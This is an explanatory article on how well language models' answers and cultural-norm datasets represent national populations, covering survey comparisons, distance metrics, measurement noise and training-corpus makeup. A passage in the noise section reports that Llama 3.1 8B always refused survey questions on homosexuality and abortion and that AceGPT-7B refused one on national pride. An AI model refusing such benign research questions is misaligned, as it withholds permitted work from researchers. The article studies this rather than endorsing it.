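# Cultural representativeness of language-model outputs and of the datasets that test them

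## What it means for a model or a dataset to represent a culture

Language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and people ask these assistants how to behave at a funeral abroad or what to bring to a colleague's wedding. To test how good the answers are, researchers have built datasets of cultural norms, which are collections of statements or short scenes that describe proper conduct in a named country. They sometimes use these datasets to train models too. Cultural representativeness is how closely a model's answers, or a dataset's entries, match the answers that people in that country would give.

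Before anyone can check the fit, they have to settle what an entry asserts. Take an invented one:

*In country X, a guest should refuse food twice before accepting.*

Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, introduced TaarofBench, a test of 450 role-play scenes about *taarof*, the Iranian system of ritual politeness. In one scene, a boss in an Iranian office offers an employee coffee, and the expected reply is to decline before accepting. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026), which presents another Persian test, opens by stating the same custom as a flat prediction: "If you offer a Persian guest food, they will refuse." The first is a claim about what a person ought to do and the second is about what a person will do, so they need different evidence.

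### Three readings of one sentence

The sentence about country X can mean that most guests there do refuse twice. It can mean that most people there approve of refusing twice, so that if you asked them in private they would tell you guests ought to do it. Or it can mean that most people know double refusal as the rule, whatever they do at the table and whatever they think of it. Here is how a researcher might test each reading, with made-up results:

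| Reading | Evidence it needs | Invented result for X |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Watch a fair selection of meals and count refusals | 40% of guests refuse twice |
| Approval | Ask people privately for their own opinion | 30% of adults approve |
| Recognised rule | Ask people what others in X expect of a guest | 95% of adults name the rule |

With these numbers, the dataset entry is true on one reading and false on the other two. An assistant can use the entry to correctly inform a visitor that "the rule here is to refuse twice", but if it uses the entry to predict what the visitor's own dinner guests will do, it will be wrong more often than right.

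The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of how a rule can survive with so little support. On this account, people follow a social norm because of what they believe about others. An *empirical expectation* is the belief that enough other people follow the rule in situations of that kind. A *normative expectation* is the belief that enough other people think one ought to follow it. Both differ from a *personal normative belief*, which is someone's own view of what people ought to do. A guest in X may find the double refusal tiresome but perform it anyway because the host seems to expect it, though the host may find it just as tiresome.

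People do misread each other in this way, which social scientists call pluralistic ignorance. The encyclopedia cites a 1972 study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords were. A researcher would have reported a different norm depending on whether they asked the landlords about themselves or about landlords in general.

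Behaviour can also be a misleading guide to social norms. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but this is not a social norm, because they would do it whether or not they expected others to. Conversely, a norm can exist even when few people follow it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived among the Ik during a famine, when starving hunters went out alone so that they would not have to share their catch. Anyone counting acts of sharing would have found very few, yet the hunters' evasions make sense only if they recognised a duty to share.

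A *cultural norm* is a rule of conduct that members of a group recognise, whether or not most of them follow it or privately approve of it. Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues, whose account the encyclopedia also covers, instead hold that a principle is a norm in a group only if a significant proportion of members personally endorse it and a significant proportion know about this endorsement. Country X, with 30% in favour, would be a borderline case under their definition.

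To measure a recognised rule, researchers need to ask people about others' views. The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber asked participants to rate how socially appropriate an action was, and rewarded them for matching the most common rating. This gave participants a reason to report the shared standard rather than their own opinions. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tests models using the same distinction between shared standards and private views. In one scene, the model has to choose between an Indian dining norm, waiting for the host, and a guest's wish to start while the food is hot.

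### Populations, samples and panels

All three readings contain the words "most people", so each needs to specify which people it means. A *population* is the whole group that a claim is about, such as all adults living in X. A *sample* is the part of that group that researchers survey.

*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) describes representativeness as the ability of one thing to stand for another, and traces disputes about representative samples back to the late nineteenth century. For cultural data, it is more useful to define *representativeness* narrowly, as how closely a set of answers matches the distribution of answers in a named population. If 60% of adults in X approve of the double refusal and 40% do not, a model that always answers "yes, they approve" gives the majority view but is far from the distribution, because it never reflects the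 40% who do not approve.

A large sample is not necessarily representative. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses the Global Study of Everyday Norms as its human benchmark. That study collected ratings from more than 25,000 participants in 90 societies, but most of the participants were university students. The ratings may represent students very well, but how well they represent older people depends on how much the generations differ. A probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection, avoids this problem. It lets researchers generalise from the sample to the population and, according to the Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines, compare one country's sample with another's.

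Psychologists have long drawn their samples mostly from Western countries, and still do. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, coined the label *WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) for the populations that psychologists study most. They cited a count of leading journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96% of subjects came from Western industrialised countries, home to 12% of the world's people. Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026), in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, examined 1,293 samples in five British journals from 2021 to 2023 and found that 67.6% were Western. Another 13.1% had no country reported, so the true share could be around 80%. Language-model research inherits some of this bias because dataset makers borrow psychologists' instruments. For example, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!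 Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, point to MoralBench, a test of models' moral judgement that rests on a theory built from WEIRD samples.

Researchers usually compare models' answers with human answers from the *World Values Survey* (WVS), a repeated survey of values on national samples. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart founded it in 1981, and it has covered more than 120 countries in waves about five years apart. According to WVS Indonesia, the survey's Indonesian branch, interviewers visit people at home and use translations of the same core questionnaire, and each national sample must cover at least 95% of the country's population. The seventh wave and its sister survey, the European Values Study, together reached more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries and regions, according to the European study's *New dataset versions*. The eighth wave began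 in January 2024.

In South Africa, a careful national sample involved face-to-face interviews with 4,000 adults in seven languages (Alexander, 2022, *Tracking the Pulse of the People*). The survey team divided the sample by province, gender, age, population group and community size. Reaching a margin of error below two percentage points took roughly three times as many interviews as other countries in the survey conduct.

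Samples elsewhere are rougher. The World Values Survey (WVS) promises random probability samples "where possible" in its brochure, and its Indonesian sample for the eighth wave has 1,370 women and 928 men. Analysts can correct a known imbalance like this by giving each man's answers somewhat more weight. The questionnaire also limits what the WVS can show about country X. Its 200 or so questions cover religion, trust, politics, family and gender, and mostly ask respondents for their own views. The results are therefore good evidence of what people approve of but much weaker evidence of what rules they recognise, and they don't show how guests behave at dinner.

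Makers of cultural datasets often have no national sample, so they use a *validator panel*, a group of people who confirm that the items in a dataset are true of a culture. The usual qualification is *lived experience*, meaning knowledge gained by living as a member of the group. The TaarofBench panel consisted of five native Persian speakers with backgrounds in language technology, linguistics and the social sciences. A validator who marks a sentence about a country as true is reporting expectations, meaning beliefs about what others there do and demand. Such reports are reasonable evidence that a rule is recognised, but only second-hand evidence of how many people privately approve of it or how many guests refuse an offer twice.

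### How a model comes to have an answer

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (usually a word or part of one) in a very large corpus. At each point in the corpus, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next becomes more likely. Formally, the program adjusts these numbers to minimize −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. Suppose the corpus has 1,000 sentences about dinner guests in X, most of them from travel guides, and the guest refuses twice in 900 of them. A model that fits this text well will give refusal a probability of about 90%, even if only 40% of real guests refuse. Pretraining fits the model to what people have written, and some groups write more than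 others relative to their size. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park and colleagues, 2025) lists Wikipedia and cleaned-up archives of the public web as the typical sources for multilingual corpora.

*Post-training* turns a pretrained model into an assistant by training it further on example answers and on human or machine preferences. Developers may show the model good answers to imitate, or show it pairs of answers with the better one labelled and train it to favour that kind. Whoever writes the examples and picks the better answers adds further judgements about what a good answer looks like. Even a small set of examples can change a model's answers considerably. Gohari Sadr and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on preferences drawn from a set of 532 training examples, and its score on scenes that call for taarof rose from 37% to 79%. The score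 counts matches with the benchmark's expected replies, so the gain shows a better fit with the rule as written down, not necessarily with how Iranians at large would reply.

### Three inferences

Arguments about models and culture tend to use one kind of evidence to support a different kind of claim. They rely mainly on three such inferences.

A direct, Western-sounding answer is weak evidence that a model's training text lacked the local norm. Most training text is in English, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that models trained mainly on English therefore follow English-speaking norms of politeness and tend to default to directness. This is plausible, but the TaarofBench results show why it needs testing. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated the benchmark's scenes into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, so the model had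 evidently learned more about taarof than its English replies revealed. Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text, did no better on the English scenes than Llama 3 itself.

Dataset builders instead infer a culture's norm from a panel's approval. AlKhamissi and colleagues call this a representation fallacy, because a few annotators cannot represent differences of class, gender, generation and religion. But if everyone in a culture knows a rule, such as the one about refusing food, any few competent adults can state it, much as a few speakers are enough to learn the local word for bread. It is hard to tell in advance which rules are this widely known. Gohari Sadr and colleagues also gave scenes to 11 native Persian speakers outside the panel, whose replies matched the expected ones in 81.8% of the scenes that call for taarof. They treat this figure as the human ceiling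 for models. But the speakers' departures from the approved reply, nearly one time in five, could equally mean that the rule didn't fit the scene or that they knew the rule and chose to ignore it.

The remaining step is to apply a national average to a person, which produces errors even when the data are perfect. If exactly 70% of adults in X approve of the double refusal, an assistant that assumes every user from X approves will be wrong about three users in ten. Assuming several majority views at once produces more errors. If three customs each have 70% approval and people's views of them are independent, only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, of adults approve of all three, so the "typical" citizen who holds every majority view belongs to a minority. A country may also be the wrong unit, because borders are only a rough stand-in for cultures.

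### Who bears the errors

If an assistant gives a visitor a false rule about a culture, the visitor may offend a host. Someone from that culture may ask for advice about their own family and be told about customs they have never followed. People who never use an assistant can also be harmed if others learn stereotypes about them from it. Pawar and colleagues list alienating users and flattening cultural identities among the harms of models with a Western slant.

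Gohari Sadr and colleagues report a case close to the running example. Two co-workers are having lunch at a company in Iran, and the user, a woman, offers the other some of her food. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played the other co-worker. It declined, citing Iranian norms, and explained that sharing food was not appropriate, "especially given our genders". Taarof calls for declining at first, but the reason given was a stereotype, because the expected reply in that scene is the same for a man and a woman. A scorer who checks only whether the co-worker refuses would pass this answer. The paper also raises the possibility that such replies reflect real inequalities in Iranian life instead of distorting them. Deciding between the two would take evidence from a broad sample of Iranians, which a panel of five can't provide.

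## Comparing models' answers with national surveys

Since 2023, researchers have asked language models questions from the World Values Survey (WVS) and similar polls and measured how much the models' answers differ from those of people in each country. They have repeatedly found that models answer most like people in rich Western countries. It is less certain how precisely this method can show which countries a particular model resembles, or what that resemblance implies for the advice the model gives.

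### From a survey question to a distance

To compare a model with a national survey, researchers turn a survey question into a multiple-choice prompt and compare the model's distribution of answers with that of the country's respondents. They can get the model's distribution by reading the probability it assigns to each answer letter as the next token, by asking the question many times and counting the replies, or by asking the model to state what percentage of people would choose each option.

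They then compare the two distributions. A common measure is *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. Call the human shares pᵢ and the model's shares qᵢ, and let mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2 be the average of the two for each answer. Then:

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

Each sum measures how poorly the average describes one of the two distributions. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

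If the model always approves, its shares are 100% and 0%, so the averages are 80% and 20%. The first sum is 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.2) = 0.151, and the second is log₂(1/0.8) = 0.322. Half of each gives a divergence of 0.236. The square root of the divergence is the Jensen-Shannon distance, and subtracting that from 1 gives a similarity score. Here are three invented models compared with X:

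| Model's answers | Divergence | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% approve | 0.236 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 70% approve, 30% don't | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 50% approve, 50% don't | 0.007 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The first model scores much lower because it leaves out the minority. But the third model, whose answers are no better than chance, scores as well as the second, which favors the majority's answer. A high similarity score therefore doesn't prove that a model's answers reflect any information about X.

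Jensen-Shannon divergence also ignores the order of the answers. Suppose everyone in X picks "a great deal" on a four-option scale that runs down to "not at all". A model that always picks the second option and a model that always picks the last both get the worst possible score, because neither ever gives the answer that people in X give. *Wasserstein distance* distinguishes the two models by measuring how far their answers would have to move along the scale to match the human ones. The first model's answers would have to move one step and the second's three. Dividing by three, the longest possible move, gives distances of 0.33 and 1.

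Researchers can also place a model on the *Inglehart-Welzel cultural map*, a chart on which political scientists plot countries. The map is based on ten survey questions about happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, petitions, God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, national priorities and the qualities people want in children. Analysts use principal component analysis to find the two weighted combinations of answers along which people differ most, and these form the map's axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and personal well-being. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. To place a model, researchers apply the same weights to its ten answers, then measure the straight-line distance from its point to each country's.

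### The first comparisons

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used Wasserstein distance to compare nine models' answers to 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center's American polls with those of the US public and of 60 groups within it. On most topics, the models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' answers differ from Republicans' on climate change. Models tuned on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. All nine models represented people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly.

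A model can score well by spreading its answers widely, as coin tosses would, without understanding the group it is compared with. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Ada, a small model without human-feedback tuning, scored 0.822 against politically moderate Americans, while the much more capable text-davinci-003 scored 0.705. Ada probably scored higher because its answers were more spread out, not because it understood moderates better. Text-davinci-003 tended to put nearly all its probability on one option, such as more than 99% on approval of Joe Biden.

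Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method worldwide using 2,556 questions from Pew and the WVS. They tested one model, from Anthropic, and used Jensen-Shannon similarity to compare its answers with those of people in each country. Its answers were most similar to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but they could still differ widely from Americans' answers. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model assigned a probability of 1.35% to the economy, which 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose.

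Durmus and colleagues also asked the model how someone from a named country would respond. When they named Russia, the model's answers became most similar overall to those of Russians, but some were caricatures. On whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, about 31% of Russians choose "morally unacceptable" and 42.1% choose "morally acceptable". The model gave these answers probabilities of 73.9% and 0.5%, respectively. When they instead translated the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish without naming a country, the model's answers did not become more similar to those of people who speak these languages.

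*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue et al., 2023) reached a similar result using cognitive tasks as well as survey questions. On the cognitive tasks, models most resembled people from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies, and the resemblance fell as a population's distance from those societies grew (r = −0.70). On psychological measures more broadly, the models were outliers compared with human data from around the world.

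Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, used the cultural map to compare five OpenAI models, up to GPT-4o in the 2024 version of the paper, with 107 countries and territories. They told each model to answer the map's ten questions as "an average human being", and repeated this with ten variants of the wording. An average of everyone surveyed would sit near the centre of the map, but GPT-4o landed 0.20 map units from Finland, 0.21 from Andorra and 0.45 from the Netherlands. It was furthest from Jordan, at 4.10, and Libya, at 4.00. All five models leaned towards self-expression values, but they varied a good deal on the axis from traditional to secular. The map is coarse, because its two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers.

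Tao and colleagues then added a nationality to the prompt, telling the model that it was an average human being born and living in, say, Thailand. For GPT-4o, this cut the mean distance to the named country from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought the model closer to 71% of countries. The distance to Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But the distance to Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, slightly more than the mean distance before nationalities were added, and the distances to Switzerland and Luxembourg rose by similar amounts. GPT-4o had been near Finland only because its default answers happened to resemble Finnish ones.

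### More countries and newer models

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, with people in 66 countries and territories on 144 World Values Survey questions. They asked each model to state a percentage for each answer, because the probabilities a model assigns to answer letters are often poorly calibrated, and they scored alignment using Wasserstein distance. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 against the United States and 0.895 against Chile. Its lowest scores were 0.786 against Egypt and 0.788 against Myanmar.

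Chile and Mongolia both scored near the top, which is hard to explain by Western bias alone. Liu and colleagues pooled the answers of all countries into an average human distribution and measured how well it matched each country. This average matched Chile and Mongolia better than DeepSeek-R1 did, so these countries rank high largely because their people's opinions are close to the world average, not because the model knows much about them. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the average did, matched some developed countries better, and matched most other countries worse.

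*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models with countries on six cultural dimensions and found a related problem. The models' answers for different countries were similar and fell near the middle of almost every scale. A country with middling values will seem well represented by such a model even if the model barely distinguishes it from its neighbours. The study therefore measures each model's fit to a country relative to the model's tendency towards the global average.

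Models built outside the West do not reliably give answers closer to local ones. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries, and reports that American values persist in the Chinese models. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested an American, a Polish and a Chinese model on 63 profiles that combined country, sex, age and education. None of the three fitted its home country best. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, fitted Chinese respondents worse than any other pairing of model and country, with a normalised Wasserstein distance of 0.436. It was by far the smallest model, which may explain part of the poor fit. The usual explanation for the general pattern is that much of the training text is in English, wherever the developer is based.

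Liu and colleagues found that switching from English to the language of a country's own questionnaire improved the match between models' answers and the country's survey results in over 82% of 240 comparisons. GPT-4's score for China, for example, rose from 0.815 to 0.853. This contradicts the result of Durmus and colleagues, who had a 2023 model translate the questions and then took its answers from its probabilities. Liu and colleagues used the survey's official translations and asked mostly newer models for percentages. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

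A model with better Danish is not necessarily better at representing Danes. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese in *Multilingual != Multicultural*. They asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write down the replies, rather than asking it direct questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each invented reply as for or against. The team compared the share in favour with the share among real respondents, and examined whether the closeness of the match was related to the model's scores on language tests.

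In Google's Gemma models, better language skills went with a closer match to survey answers in all four languages. OpenAI's models did not show this pattern outside English. The published version added a third family, OLMo, whose results were also mixed, and Rystrøm and colleagues concluded that there was no consistent link between language skills and the match with survey answers. A better predictor of the match was self-consistency, the degree to which a model took the same stances when asked again. When the team repeatedly resampled the World Values Survey (WVS) respondents, the samples' answers correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84, while the models' repeated answers correlated less strongly. An upgrade that only makes a model more consistent can therefore look like an improvement in its cultural knowledge.

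Naming the country works better with recent models than it did with GPT-4o. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, telling GPT-5 to answer as a member of the target country raised its score from 0.835 to 0.895 for China and from 0.883 to 0.913 for Germany, so the gain extended to a Western country. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on the map's ten indicators for 40 countries. The models were accurate about where countries stand now but unreliable about how they have changed. A model that can describe a country's position accurately may still not answer that way by default. Tao and colleagues' original finding was about these default answers, which matter most to users who never mention where they live.

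### From opinions to advice

People ask assistants for advice more often than they ask them to fill in questionnaires. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, wrote ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or to leave ageing parents for a job abroad. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered them for users from ten countries. The prompts were in English or the local language, and some included a sentence such as "I am from India."

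Two other language models scored each of the 840 pieces of advice from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). From each score, Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score for the country's own values, calculated from WVS answers and rescaled to the same range.

On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey scores. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Japan was the only country for which the advice was less individualist than the survey scores, by 0.43 points. The advice was furthest from local values on marriage and women's careers. When a user wanted to challenge a manager, the advice was slightly more deferential than the survey scores. Jeripity Venkata interprets the Japanese result as a sign that the models reproduce an outdated stereotype of Japan as a group-minded society.

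The scores behind these gaps point to a simpler explanation:

| | Nigeria | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the advice | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Average score from the survey | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Gap | +1.85 | −0.43 |

The models gave Nigerian and Japanese users almost equally individualist advice. Nearly all of the contrast between the two countries comes from the survey scores, which are doubtful. On several items, a country scores exactly 1.00 or 5.00. According to the paper, these scores are averages at the ends of the answer scale, but an average can be that extreme only if every respondent gave the same extreme answer. More likely, the rescaling stretched the differences between countries. A rescaling that stretched them less would change the size of the gaps and could change the sign of Japan's gap.

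The scoring of the advice has problems too. The two judges' scores correlated at only 0.575, and no human rated the replies. The judging prompt also named the user's country, so a judge's biases about Nigerians or Japanese people could have affected its score. If the judges share the individualist leaning of the models they scored, their scores may not reveal it.

The models' advice varied by country. Indian users got advice that averaged about 3.0, while the American baseline was 4.2. The audit is reasonable evidence that the advice leans individualist for most users, but weak evidence of how large the lean is in any particular country.

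### How much of the result is noise?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) showed in *Randomness, Not Representation* that models answer opinion questions less consistently than people do. A person who says that religion is very important will usually say so again the next day, even if the pollster reverses the order of the options. The researchers put 180 opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changed only the format. They reversed the order of the options in some versions, and had the model reply with a number in some and with the full text of an option in others. Changing the format alone often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in their data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

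Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving people from one country and saving people from another, and reported that it values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries to show how the answer scale can affect the result. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it picked "no preference" every time. Either result alone would mislead a reader about how firm the preference is.

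Khan and colleagues also found that prompts failed to steer models towards a country's views. They told the models to answer as people from each of 15 countries, then compared the results with real people's answers. With a standard prompt, the models were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as countries were from each other. An automated search for a better prompt reduced this to 1.94 times. Part of that gap probably comes from comparing single answers with national averages. On a four-point scale, a single answer can only score 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. If a country's average is 0.5, any single answer, whether from a model or a citizen, misses by at least 0.17, which is more than the typical difference between countries.

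Other evidence suggests that the comparisons are steadier than these results imply. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options and recalculated each model's score against every country, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.966 to 0.997. The two findings are compatible because a change of format can shift a model's answers without much changing which countries they are closest to. Asking for percentages may also give steadier results than asking for a single choice. Khan and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from one narrow test, but they don't claim that survey comparisons are worthless.

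Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, turned the objection into a number. They put the map's ten questions to 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. To measure chance variation, they asked each question ten times with the same prompt. To measure sensitivity to wording, they used 30 prompts, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent with a neutral, a friendly or a combative tone. For each model and question, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

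NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the answers across the repeated runs, and σ_prompt is that across the 30 prompts. The denominator, σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers to that question. If the ratio is above 1, the variation within a model is larger than the typical difference between models.

The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 pairs of model and question that could be scored, and the worst ratio was 5.56. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed on two. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 map units, comparable to the distance between quite different countries, but hardly moved Qwen2.5-3B.

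Llama 3.1 8B always refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B, a model developed for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad could not place either model on the map without those answers. Safety training tends to make models avoid these questions, which are also among those on which countries differ most.

The ratio is a good test of whether two models can be told apart but a poor test of whether models are Western. Suppose that on a question with a ten-point scale, adults in country X average 3, and countries' averages have a standard deviation of 2. Twelve models average around 9, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between them, and each varies by 0.1 between runs and by 0.2 between prompts. The ratio is (0.1 + 0.2)/0.15 = 2, so every model fails, even though all twelve stay about six points away from X across runs and prompts.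 Adding a thirteenth model that always answers 1 raises the standard deviation between models to about 2.1 and lowers the ratio for the original twelve to about 0.14, though their answers haven't changed. A test of whether a model is distinguishable from a country should instead divide the noise by the standard deviation between countries, which gives 0.15 here.

The Western cluster replicated. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, including the Chinese ones, fell in the self-expression half of the map. They point out that this might reflect the test as much as the models, since they asked only ten questions, all in English. But Liu and colleagues, who asked 144 questions in English, also found that the models' answers matched most countries less well than the United States. It is less clear how far the lean would persist in other languages, because Liu and colleagues usually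 found a closer match when they switched to local languages. On the vertical axis, however, the ten models ranged from −1.72, well towards the traditional end, to 3.96, far towards the secular end. Tao and colleagues had found a similar spread among OpenAI's models. The lean towards self-expression values is therefore repeatable, but it does not amount to a full match with the outlook of any Western country.

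A rough way to sort the claims in the literature is to compare the differences they report with the shifts caused by changing a prompt's tone. Tao and colleagues report a distance of 4.10 map units between GPT-4o's default answers and Jordan's. This is larger than any shift that a change of tone produced, so it is safe to say that the default answers were far from Jordanian ones. Finland, at 0.20, and the Netherlands, at 0.45, differ by only a quarter of a unit, and a friendlier prompt could easily reverse their order.

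### Outside the questionnaire

Even a model that matched a national survey perfectly might not behave in line with its answers in conversation. People's answers to values surveys correlate to some extent with their behavior. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of models, because a model may arrive at its answers through a very different process than a person does.

In a test closer to ordinary use, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism in one version and collectivism in the other. They then asked the models to rate the candidates. Some ratings changed markedly when the models had to explain their reasoning first. They also changed when the prompt cast the model as a career coach instead of a hiring manager, although the role should not alter what makes a good letter. If a model's preferences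 depend on such details, its answers to a questionnaire are a poor guide to how it would handle a real application.

Czolgowski and Iyasele recount an earlier benchmark by Meister and colleagues, in which models could accurately describe a group's spread of opinion but often failed to reproduce it when they answered as individual members. The survey method of Liu and colleagues measures the first ability, but most conversations depend on something closer to the second, because a user gets one reply rather than a distribution of answers.

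A perfect match is not always desirable either. Santurkar and colleagues present their scores as a probe, not a target, partly because some groups hold views, such as racist ones, that an assistant should not echo. A national distribution can also combine groups whose shared answers are quite different. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) examines this in the WVS by comparing ethnically mixed countries with more uniform ones.

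A match with the WVS also does not show whether a model can identify a society's rules, because the survey mostly records what people themselves approve of. A model could match every percentage and still fail to report that nearly everyone in X recognises the double refusal as the rule, which a visitor invited to dinner needs to know.

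## Tracing cultural defaults to the training text

The usual explanation for the Western lean in models' answers is that Western writing dominates their training text. To test this, researchers have to search that text, or change it and see whether the answers change. Comparing the answers with the World Values Survey can't test the explanation, because it doesn't examine the training text.

### How a frequency becomes a default

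Suppose a corpus has 1,000 passages about what a bride wore, 900 with a white dress and 100 with a red one. A model that fits this corpus well would give "white" a probability of 90% and "red" 10%. How often users read about a red dress depends on how the software picks a word.

Most software has a setting called *temperature*, written T. The software raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

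p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.1 becomes 0.01. After rescaling, that is about 99% and 1%.

| Setting | White | Red |
|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 75% | 25% |
| T = 1 (probabilities unchanged) | 90% | 10% |
| T = 0.5 | 99% | 1% |
| Always take the likeliest word | 100% | 0% |

Another common setting, *top-p*, keeps the most likely words until their probabilities reach a chosen total, often 95%, and discards the rest. If 960 of the 1,000 passages had mentioned white, that word alone would pass 95% and the model would never describe the dress as red. A choice that is merely common in the text can therefore become nearly universal in the output without any further training.

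The answer also depends on whether the prompt names a country. If 50 of the 1,000 passages describe weddings in country X and 40 of those mention red, a model that has learned the link between X and red will give red a probability of 80% when the user names X, but will still answer "white" when the user names no country. However, 50 passages may be too few for the model to learn the link, in which case it will answer "white" even for X. Researchers tracing a default therefore need to know how much training text there is about each culture and which customs it describes.

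### What the text contains

Most large open corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive with data going back to 2008. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) lists GPT-3, BLOOM and Falcon among the models trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl.

Common Crawl publishes the share of its pages by top-level domain. In its 2026 crawls, 45% of pages came from .com and .net, which don't reliably indicate location. European domains such as .de and .ru supplied 29.7%, Asian ones 8.9% and African ones 0.6%. The Czech domain supplied 1.1%, nearly twice as much as all African domains combined. Many African sites use .com addresses, so the true African share is higher, but so is the American one, since few American sites use .us. The archive was more lopsided in 2009, when .com and .net made up 80% of pages and African domains 0.03%.

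English is the most common language of websites, with a 49.5% share in W3Techs's August 2026 survey. Spanish was second at 6%, and Chinese was not in the top seven. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, with five languages on average, so a survey that counts only one language per site will miss the others. A count of websites also doesn't describe a training corpus, because a model learns only from the pages that a crawler reaches and a developer keeps. The 16 most common domains in Common Crawl include the Dutch and Czech domains but not China's .cn.

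The language of a text is also a strong clue to the places it describes. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) examined which countries the captions in several large image collections referred to, including some collections built from Common Crawl. English captions over-represented the United States, Britain and Canada and under-represented Africa and South America, while Japanese captions referred most often to Japan. If ordinary web text follows the same pattern, a mostly English corpus will contain little about weddings in Lagos, even though many Nigerians write in English.

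In some languages, state media produce a large share of the text on the web. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million state media articles in 114 languages and measured their share of the crawled web, which reached 17.8% in Uyghur. The study also separated outlets whose editorial line the state controls from those it only owns or funds. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages in English crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

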